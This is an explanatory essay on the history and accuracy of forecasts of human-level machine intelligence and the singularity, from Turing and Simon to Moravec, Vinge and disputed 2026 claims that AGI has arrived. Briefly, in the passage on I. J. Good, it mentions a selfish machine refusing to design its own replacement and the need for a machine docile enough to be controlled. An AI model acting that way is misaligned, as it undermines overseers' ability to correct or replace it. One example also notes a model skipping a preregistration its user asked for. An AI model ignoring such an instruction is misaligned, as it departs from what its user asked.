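# Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence and the singularity: their accuracy and influence

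## What is being forecast and how a forecast can be judged

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, mathematicians, inventors and novelists have published dates by which they expect machines to match human intelligence. Many also predicted that this would lead to a period of runaway change, known as the singularity, or to the joining of human minds to machines. Some of the dates passed long ago, and others are decades away. Admirers of the forecasts founded institutes and associations to prepare for the predicted events or hasten them, and governments and investors now consult similar forecasts when they plan. The forecasts are hard to judge because the central event either has not happened yet or, as several heads of AI companies have claimed since the summer of 2026, has only just happened.

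### Three different events

Human-level machine intelligence means machines that can do the full range of intellectual tasks as well as people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a later name for much the same target, and people who use the term mostly define it by work. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. People who survey AI researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much stricter standard than matching a typical person at most tasks.

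The singularity is a predicted time after which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Authors disagree about what would cause it. The best-known candidate is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which then design still more intelligent ones. Human-level machines could arrive without an intelligence explosion, since progress would level off if each improvement made the next one harder to find.

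Merging covers brain implants, nanoscale devices in the brain, and mind uploading, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Merging depends on surgery and neuroscience as well as computing, so it could happen long after the other two events, or never.

Even within the first of these targets, changing the definition can move the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the authors checked, gives an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast, meaning the date by which the middle respondent sees a 50% chance, was 2047 for HLMI, which concerns every task, and 2116 for the "full automation of labour", which concerns every occupation. The two dates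 are 69 years apart, although one might expect them to be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Rewording the question while keeping the definition fixed also shifts the answers, by ten to 15 years.

Some disagreements over dates arise because people are forecasting different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it changes wages, productivity or the balance of power. Productivity gains in American factories appeared two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. The delays may be shorter for software, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

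### The parts of a forecast

A usable forecast has a target, a date, a probability and reasons. Published forecasts often lack at least one. "Machines will be as intelligent as people by 2040" has a date, but its target is vague and it includes no probability or reasons.

The most serious omission is the probability. An author who meant 60% and one who meant 95% have written the same sentence, but if 2040 passes without the predicted event, the miss counts much more heavily against the author who meant 95%.

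The grounds for a forecast matter because readers can test them before the forecast date. For example, a forecaster might derive a date from the falling price of computing, assuming that a computer as powerful as the brain will be enough for human-level intelligence. Anyone can check the price each year. The assumption about the brain is harder to check, and if it is wrong, the forecast may fail even though prices fall as predicted. A forecast may also come true by luck, for reasons its author never considered.

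People also publish forecast dates to influence others. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). This influence can affect whether a forecast comes true. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, became a planning target for the chip industry, and Gordon Moore came to regard it as more or less self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues expect AGI forecasts to have the same effect, because optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may bring AGI closer, and pessimistic ones may do the reverse.

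### Judging a forecast before its event

Writing in early 2026, before the strongest claims that AGI had arrived, Sarma and colleagues pointed out that no forecast of AGI had yet resolved. They treat AGI as a one-time event that had not occurred, so on their view nobody has a track record in predicting it. Forecasts can still be checked indirectly in four ways.

The simplest way to judge a forecast is to check whether its deadline has passed without the predicted event. An author who was nearly certain that human-level machines would exist by 2000 was wrong. This test requires a clear target and a firm date, and it can count strongly only against confident forecasts. If someone gave such machines a 30% chance of arriving by 2000, their absence is only weak evidence against the forecast.

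A reader can also check the same author's shorter-term predictions. Writers who put human-level machines decades ahead have often predicted earlier developments too, such as a computer beating a chess champion or a telephone that translates speech. These give dozens of outcomes to check before the main forecast can be tested. But a strict reader and a generous one may disagree widely about how many came true. Accurate predictions about technology, such as the price of chips, may also say little about whether the author's reasoning about human-level machines is sound.

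Comparing a forecast with others is quick and often useful, since a date far from everyone else's needs unusually good grounds. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters are not independent. They read one another, and Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share friends and incentives, so they can err in the same direction. Fifty forecasts based on the same model of computing growth are closer to one independent forecast than to fifty.

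The remaining check is calibration on related short-term questions. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam by December and it passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and forecasters are judged on their average over many questions. Answering 50% to every question gives an average of 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average has done worse than that.

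A good score on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, is well calibrated on the questions that have resolved, but those are mostly short-term and well specified, unlike the question of when machines will match people. Sarma and colleagues also cite a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions, argued about the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially at the end. At least one kind of expertise had failed to carry over, but an outsider can't tell which from the result.

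### Why missed deadlines mislead

Until the predicted event happens, a forecast can be proved wrong only once its date has passed. A forecast of 2000 could be proved wrong when that year ended, but a forecast of 2100 cannot be proved wrong in 2026, even if it is a poor one.

Suppose 100 forecasters each name a different year from 2001 to 2100, and 2026 ends without human-level machines. A critic who lists the failed forecasts at that point will have 26, all of them too early. This list can't show whether the group as a whole leaned early or late, because it would be the same whether the machines later arrived in 2030 or 2090. If they arrived in 2030, 29 forecasts would have been too early and 70 too late. If they arrived in 2090, 89 would have been too early and ten too late.

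A list of missed deadlines counts against the people on it and may show that they were overconfident, but it cannot show whether forecasters as a group tend to predict dates that are too early. Judging that also requires the forecasts whose dates have not yet passed. The full set sometimes gives a partial answer before human-level machine intelligence arrives. If more than half of the forecast dates have passed without it, the median forecast was too early.

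A recent announcement in mathematics tested forecasts that had put a result many years away. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in the field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Metaculus users had been expecting a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July had expected one in the 2040s. He grants that many users rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026. According to a list he reproduces, the mathematician Terence Tao said "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement.

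On 19 November, none of those dates had been shown to be wrong. Anyone compiling bad forecasts of a proof that day could have listed only those that were too early. Matt Schwartz, who had bet in December 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026, still looked likely to lose, but he later collected $200. The case shows that forecasts can be too late without anyone being able to tell until the event happens. But it is one event, in a field where a computer can check the answer, and it doesn't justify assuming that AGI forecasts also tend to be too late.

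### The dispute in late 2026

Some prominent people now say that AGI has arrived. If they are right, every forecast of a later date was wrong, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's well-known forecast of 2029.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the world was already in the singularity. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Astra's results were high but uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system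 to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The Riemann proof prompted louder claims. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, and two organisations of Lean users certified it within a day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No human yet fully understands it. Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, declared that superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, was here and welcomed his readers to the singularity. He identified no model and offered no specific evidence, according to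 El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did give an argument, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He reasons that no human achievement has demanded more intellect than this proof, so raw intelligence can no longer be what holds AI back in other fields, and machines will soon automate AI research itself. Wang presents this last step, the intelligence explosion, as imminent rather than already under way.

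Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk by listing things machines still cannot do, including driving in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. He also said that robots fall well short of an untrained eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). This is a fair objection to a claim of superintelligence but a weaker one to a claim of AGI, because many definitions of AGI leave out physical work. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for "Exceptional AGI", a system at least equal to the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought it plausible by 2030.

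The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, denies that the proof means AGI has arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that AGI would not have needed a gifted mathematician to steer it for months. That holds only if AGI must by definition work independently, and by Alpöge's own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. Marcus's stronger argument is that Lean can check at once whether a step is valid, and came with a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, while business and medicine have nothing comparable. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* leaves the matter open, allowing that the ability may not reach far beyond mathematics and code.

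Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defined AGI before giving a verdict, which Huang and Brockman had not done. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, a definition that excludes most actual jobs. His answer for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost". When he told the model to carry out original research, it found a good question about company registration fees and produced a paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long and unpublishable as it stood, and the model had skipped the preregistration he asked for.

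In October 2026, Hassabis predicted that AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025, he had said it was five to ten years away. According to Tom's Guide, he thinks AI systems still can't keep learning from experience, retain what they have learned, or reason without basic mistakes.

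## Simon, Newell, Minsky and Good: human-level machines within the twentieth century

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its account of AI forecasts with this estimate.

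No program fulfilled Turing's forecast by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled about a third of the judges at a contest in London, although many researchers thought the persona gave it an excuse for bad answers. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Turing was 14 or 25 years too early, depending on whether the chatbot counts. But his forecast was only about conversation, and a machine can win the imitation game without being able to do the full range of intellectual tasks.

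### The programs behind the optimism

Turing was writing about machines that nobody had built, but by 1957 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had programs to demonstrate. Newell had been using computers to simulate human thought since the autumn of 1955, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). With the programmer J. C. Shaw, he and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in logic, and then the General Problem Solver, which they intended for many kinds of puzzle.

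Both programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one. The section "Allen Newell" in *This Could Be Important* lists some of them: looking for the step that best closes the gap to the goal, working backwards from the goal, and breaking the problem into smaller goals.

Simon explained why he thought this mattered in an after-dinner speech on 14 November 1957, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Computers could already handle problems that had been expressed in numbers and had a reliable method of solution. In most of an executive's decisions, the goal is vague or no such method is known. Simon claimed that heuristics had begun to let computers handle these problems too. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces his evidence, which included a program that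 learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

Other early results were just as encouraging. Michie (1973) recalled in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that Arthur Samuel's checkers program eventually played at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. This undermined the popular saying that you only get out of a computer what you put in.

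Predictions of human-level intelligence based on these programs rested on two assumptions. Luke Muehlhauser describes them in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for which he tracked down the originals of many early predictions. Some researchers believed that whatever produces great chess also produces intelligent behaviour in general, so a machine that mastered chess would be most of the way to human-level intelligence. Some also expected to work out how people think within years.

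### Four predictions for 1967

In the same speech Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

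He also said that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. This was the forecast of human-level intelligence, and he gave no more specific date for it.

The chess prediction came true almost thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Some people had doubted it from the start. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes one who read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". The assumption that made chess important turned out to be wrong, because Deep Blue won by examining enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else.

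Whether the prediction about mathematics came true depends on how strictly one reads "discover". In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, but people had supplied the conjecture. The prediction can be called 29 years late if proving a theorem that people had already conjectured counts as discovering it.

Nobody can say for certain whether the music prediction came true, because Simon didn't specify which critics had to approve or how much value was "considerable". He told his audience that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting. The psychology prediction failed because most psychologists went on stating their theories in forms other than computer models. Such models did become an established way of studying the mind, and Newell spent the rest of his career on them.

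### "Any work that a man can do"

In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrongly predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level machines, because Simon predicts in the same passage that people would keep many jobs. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work it is relatively best at. He expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some manual work on rough ground, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

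This context weakens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, so Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still have work. He said the first part was true "technologically" and the second was a matter of economics. The context does rule out the common reading that he expected machines to replace everyone by 1980. His list of jobs that would resist automation has also proved more accurate than his date. Yann LeCun argued in 2026 that machines still fell short of people, citing driving and robotics as examples.

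### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking, went further than Simon and asked what would happen after machines overtook people. Turing had touched on this in 1951. He thought that once thinking machines had started, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Good supplied a mechanism. The best-known version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), and it has five steps:

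1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

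The third step is the weak one. By definition the machine is better than any person at design, so it can design better machines than people can, but this doesn't mean it can design one better than itself. Even if it can, the gains might shrink with each round.

Good had considered a version of this objection in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. He also worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

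Good guessed his dates separately, because his argument does not imply any. In the 1962 essay, the first step is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he regarded as the main difficulty. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more again. People would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He started his cost estimate from the human cerebral cortex, which has roughly ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He admitted that the estimate might be too high, since future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

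Good's predicted dates moved later over time. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In the 1965 paper, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the century. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was then 24 years away.

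All these dates passed without such a machine. The 1965 forecast should be judged least harshly, because "more probable than not" may mean little more than 50%. If Good meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for someone who said 50%. The miss also doesn't refute his argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends on a machine that nobody had built by 2000.

Good was right about some of the engineering. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to do many things in parallel. The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks running on highly parallel chips, whereas the Logic Theorist manipulated symbols according to written rules. In 1962 Good had also described what people would have to settle for if he was wrong and machine intelligence had a limit. Much like the language models of the early 2020s,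 these machines would search vast stores of information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

### Minsky and the *Life* interview

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was more cautious about dates than his reputation suggests. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, before anyone prominent claimed that they had. He was bolder in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then computers were beating the best chess players, but they could not hold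 a conversation or reliably recognise everyday objects.

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach also reported that colleagues thought this too optimistic and commonly estimated 15 years.

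Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found good reasons to believe him. The *Life* article calls Turing "Ronald" and misspells the name of its subject, the Stanford robot Shakey. It also claims that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when the real robot could barely manage straight corridors. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky's long written rebuttal would help to settle the matter, but Muehlhauser didn't find a copy. The timeline in *Life* is also far shorter than any in Minsky's own writing, so it is poor evidence of what he believed.

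Minsky later said that he had really shared the view of John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, who thought human-level machines could take anywhere from four to 400 years. Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's remark back only to 1977, but a letter from Stanford University (1972) shows that McCarthy held much the same view five years earlier. He told the British AI researcher Donald Michie that machines more intelligent than people might take five years or 500, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. The letter was written less than two years after the *Life* article, which makes Minsky's account more plausible, though it can't show what Minsky thought in 1970.

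### Dreyfus and the trouble with small problems

The most substantial early critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He saw striking early success followed by a stall in game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. He attributed this to a difference between how people think and how the programs worked. A chess player notices that part of the board looks weak and concentrates there, without first counting through the alternatives. A listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. Dreyfus argued that researchers could not reduce these abilities to explicit rules, so adding more rules to a program would not bring it closer to human intelligence.

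Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be a weak attack by an outsider, but after reading it he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues also call Dreyfus very prescient. They compare his work with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where researchers founded the field. The Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, since they came from experts describing their own work, but Dreyfus's turned out to be closer to the truth.

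Dreyfus also made mistakes. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to computers running hand-written symbolic rules. Taken literally, these claims have fared badly, because neural networks on digital computers now do much of what he said machines could not. He also mocked chess programs and reported that a ten-year-old had beaten one, but in 1967 he lost a game to MIT's program Mac Hack. His hostile tone gave the people who most needed to hear his argument an excuse to ignore it. Armstrong and colleagues think he could have influenced the field for the better if he had been less antagonistic.

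AI researchers came to call part of the difficulty the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for an answer must choose among possibilities, and their number grows enormously as the problem gets bigger. Michie gave figures from DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. One small molecule with nine carbon atoms had 405 possible structures, and another with 20 had more than 14 million. DENDRAL could narrow the second list to a single candidate, but only by using laboratory data and a great deal of stored knowledge of chemistry. A program could therefore do well on a small problem by searching but fail on a larger version unless someone supplied the right knowledge.

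Everyday tasks can require knowledge with no obvious limit. Michie pointed out that the computer on board the Apollo spacecraft could fly to the Moon and back with simple equations, while a trip to the tobacconist was much harder to program because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. People underestimate the difficulty of such tasks because they have practised them all their lives. Simon and Newell succeeded with logic and puzzles, where the rules are few and known in advance, so their results were a poor guide to how long everyday tasks would take to program.

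### What other researchers expected

Some of their contemporaries were less optimistic. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the Dartmouth workshop and expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. But he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

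The first known survey of researchers gives numbers. In 1973 Michie published the results of a poll taken the year before among 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. It asked how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the answers from a more readable table that other researchers published the same year:

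| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | none |

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* states that almost all respondents expected to wait more than 20 years, which doesn't fit the 27%. The two accounts probably count answers of "20 years" differently.

By Muehlhauser's figures, nearly three-quarters of respondents expected a longer wait than Simon had in 1960. This supports his view that the best-known quotations were more optimistic than the field as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the 1950s and 1960s, because by 1972 researchers had already seen many projects disappoint. Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about one.

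The survey respondents as a group were also too early, though by much less than Simon. The median respondent expected human-level machines in 20 to 50 years, and that period ended in 2022 without them. Only the 42% who expected to wait more than 50 years can still be right. The poll included no question about confidence, whereas respondents to later surveys have given probabilities.

Muehlhauser considered whether, as an outsider at the time, he could have known whom to believe. He thinks he might well have shared the optimism if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mainly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't be sure, since he knows how the forecasts turned out.

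### Did failed forecasts cause the funding cuts?

A common story holds that researchers promised human-level machines, missed their deadlines, and lost their funding in the mid-1970s, the start of the first "AI winter". The best evidence for it comes from Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. His survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), includes a chapter titled "Past Disappointments", and he blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. He was most critical of work aimed at general-purpose robots. The council published the survey in 1973 with replies from other researchers, including Michie, and the government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

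Even here, missed forecasts were only one factor. The council commissioned the survey because it was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and needed to decide what to do with them. It also relied on a newcomer's judgement. Lighthill (1973) introduced the survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

The dates are also a problem for the story, because most of the famous forecasts had not yet failed by 1973, even if funders had stopped believing them. Only Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions had expired. Good's 1962 guess had five years left, Simon's twenty-year forecast had seven, and Minsky's forecast, which allowed a generation, ran into the 1990s.

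In the United States, several cuts had more specific causes. The government stopped paying for machine translation after an advisory committee found in 1966 that nobody had produced a usable machine translation of general scientific text or was about to. Neural network research lost its funding after Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 proving that simple networks had severe limits. The Mansfield Amendment required DARPA, the defence research agency that funded much American AI, to favour work with a military purpose over basic research. Researchers were adjusting before Lighthill wrote. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, addressed to DARPA under its earlier name, describes a turn towards specific applications such as computer vision and tools for mathematicians.

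Historians disagree about whether total funding fell. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, says the promise of useful applications kept it up, and calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes". Muehlhauser did not collect funding figures, so his review can't settle the dispute. On this evidence, failed promises contributed to the British cuts but do not explain the American ones, which had more to do with particular technical failures and a change in defence policy.

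The failed forecasts had a clearer effect on the researchers, most of whom had become wary of predicting human-level machines by the mid-1970s. When AI again attracted heavy funding in the early 1980s, most of it went to expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. In 1984 a panel of senior researchers warned that expectations were once again too high, and introduced the phrase "AI winter" for what might follow. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three that individuals published between 1971 and 1992, all based on the growth of computing power.

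## Moravec and Vinge: dates from the growth of computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought early AI had disappointed mainly because its computers were far too weak. He estimated how much computing the human brain does, then used the falling price of computers to predict that a machine that powerful would be cheap in the 2020s. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the same trend to predict superhuman intelligence by 2030. Both dates are now close enough that the forecasts can be compared with real machines.

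### From the retina to the brain

Moravec presented the method in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) and revised it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The 1998 calculation has four steps:

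1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all brain tissue does as much computing for its size, matching the brain takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.
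4. Human-like machines will make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which Moravec took to mean about $1,000 for the computer. The price trend shows when $1,000 will buy 100 million MIPS.

The last step depends heavily on the rate of improvement. In a summary of his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997, about a millionth of what he thought was needed. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. Moravec found that computing power had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the 1990s. Each rate gives a different date:

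| Doubling time | Time needed for 20 doublings | Date, counting from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 years | 2017 |
| 18 months | 30 years | 2027 |
| 24 months | 40 years | 2037 |

Moravec's own date, the 2020s, therefore left room for progress to slow from its 1990s rate. The starting point matters less than the rate. High-end desktop machines reached 1,000 MIPS in about 1999, so computing power still had to grow 100,000-fold. That takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, which gives a date of 2024.

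Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so he could have explained a very different result by choosing a different fraction.

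### Why the estimate changed

Moravec later described how his estimates had developed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). The table combines that account with the dates in the two works:

| Written | Computing needed to match the brain, in operations per second | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project costing a few billion dollars, in about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
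| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

The first two dates assumed a national effort like the Apollo programme or the weapons laboratories, but nobody funded one. Moravec was also more hopeful in those years about intelligence itself. In an early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought a suitable system could make it possible to reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

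Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998 because he switched from scaling up the retina by number of neurons to scaling it up by volume. He made the change because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He defended it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), an exchange with readers of the 1998 paper. Two small neurons take as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get the most computing out of each unit of volume.

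A tenfold increase in the computing power required should have delayed Moravec's date by about five years, or just over three doublings at 18 months each. It didn't, because new data showed that the price of computing had been falling faster than he had assumed in 1988. The two revisions happened to cancel out. Because the first revision made his forecast harder to meet, it is difficult to dismiss as wishful thinking.

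### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

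He described four ways it could happen:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge expected Good's intelligence explosion to follow and called the event the singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, apparently for ordinary technological progress that kept accelerating, but Vinge considered the creation of superhuman minds essential to it.

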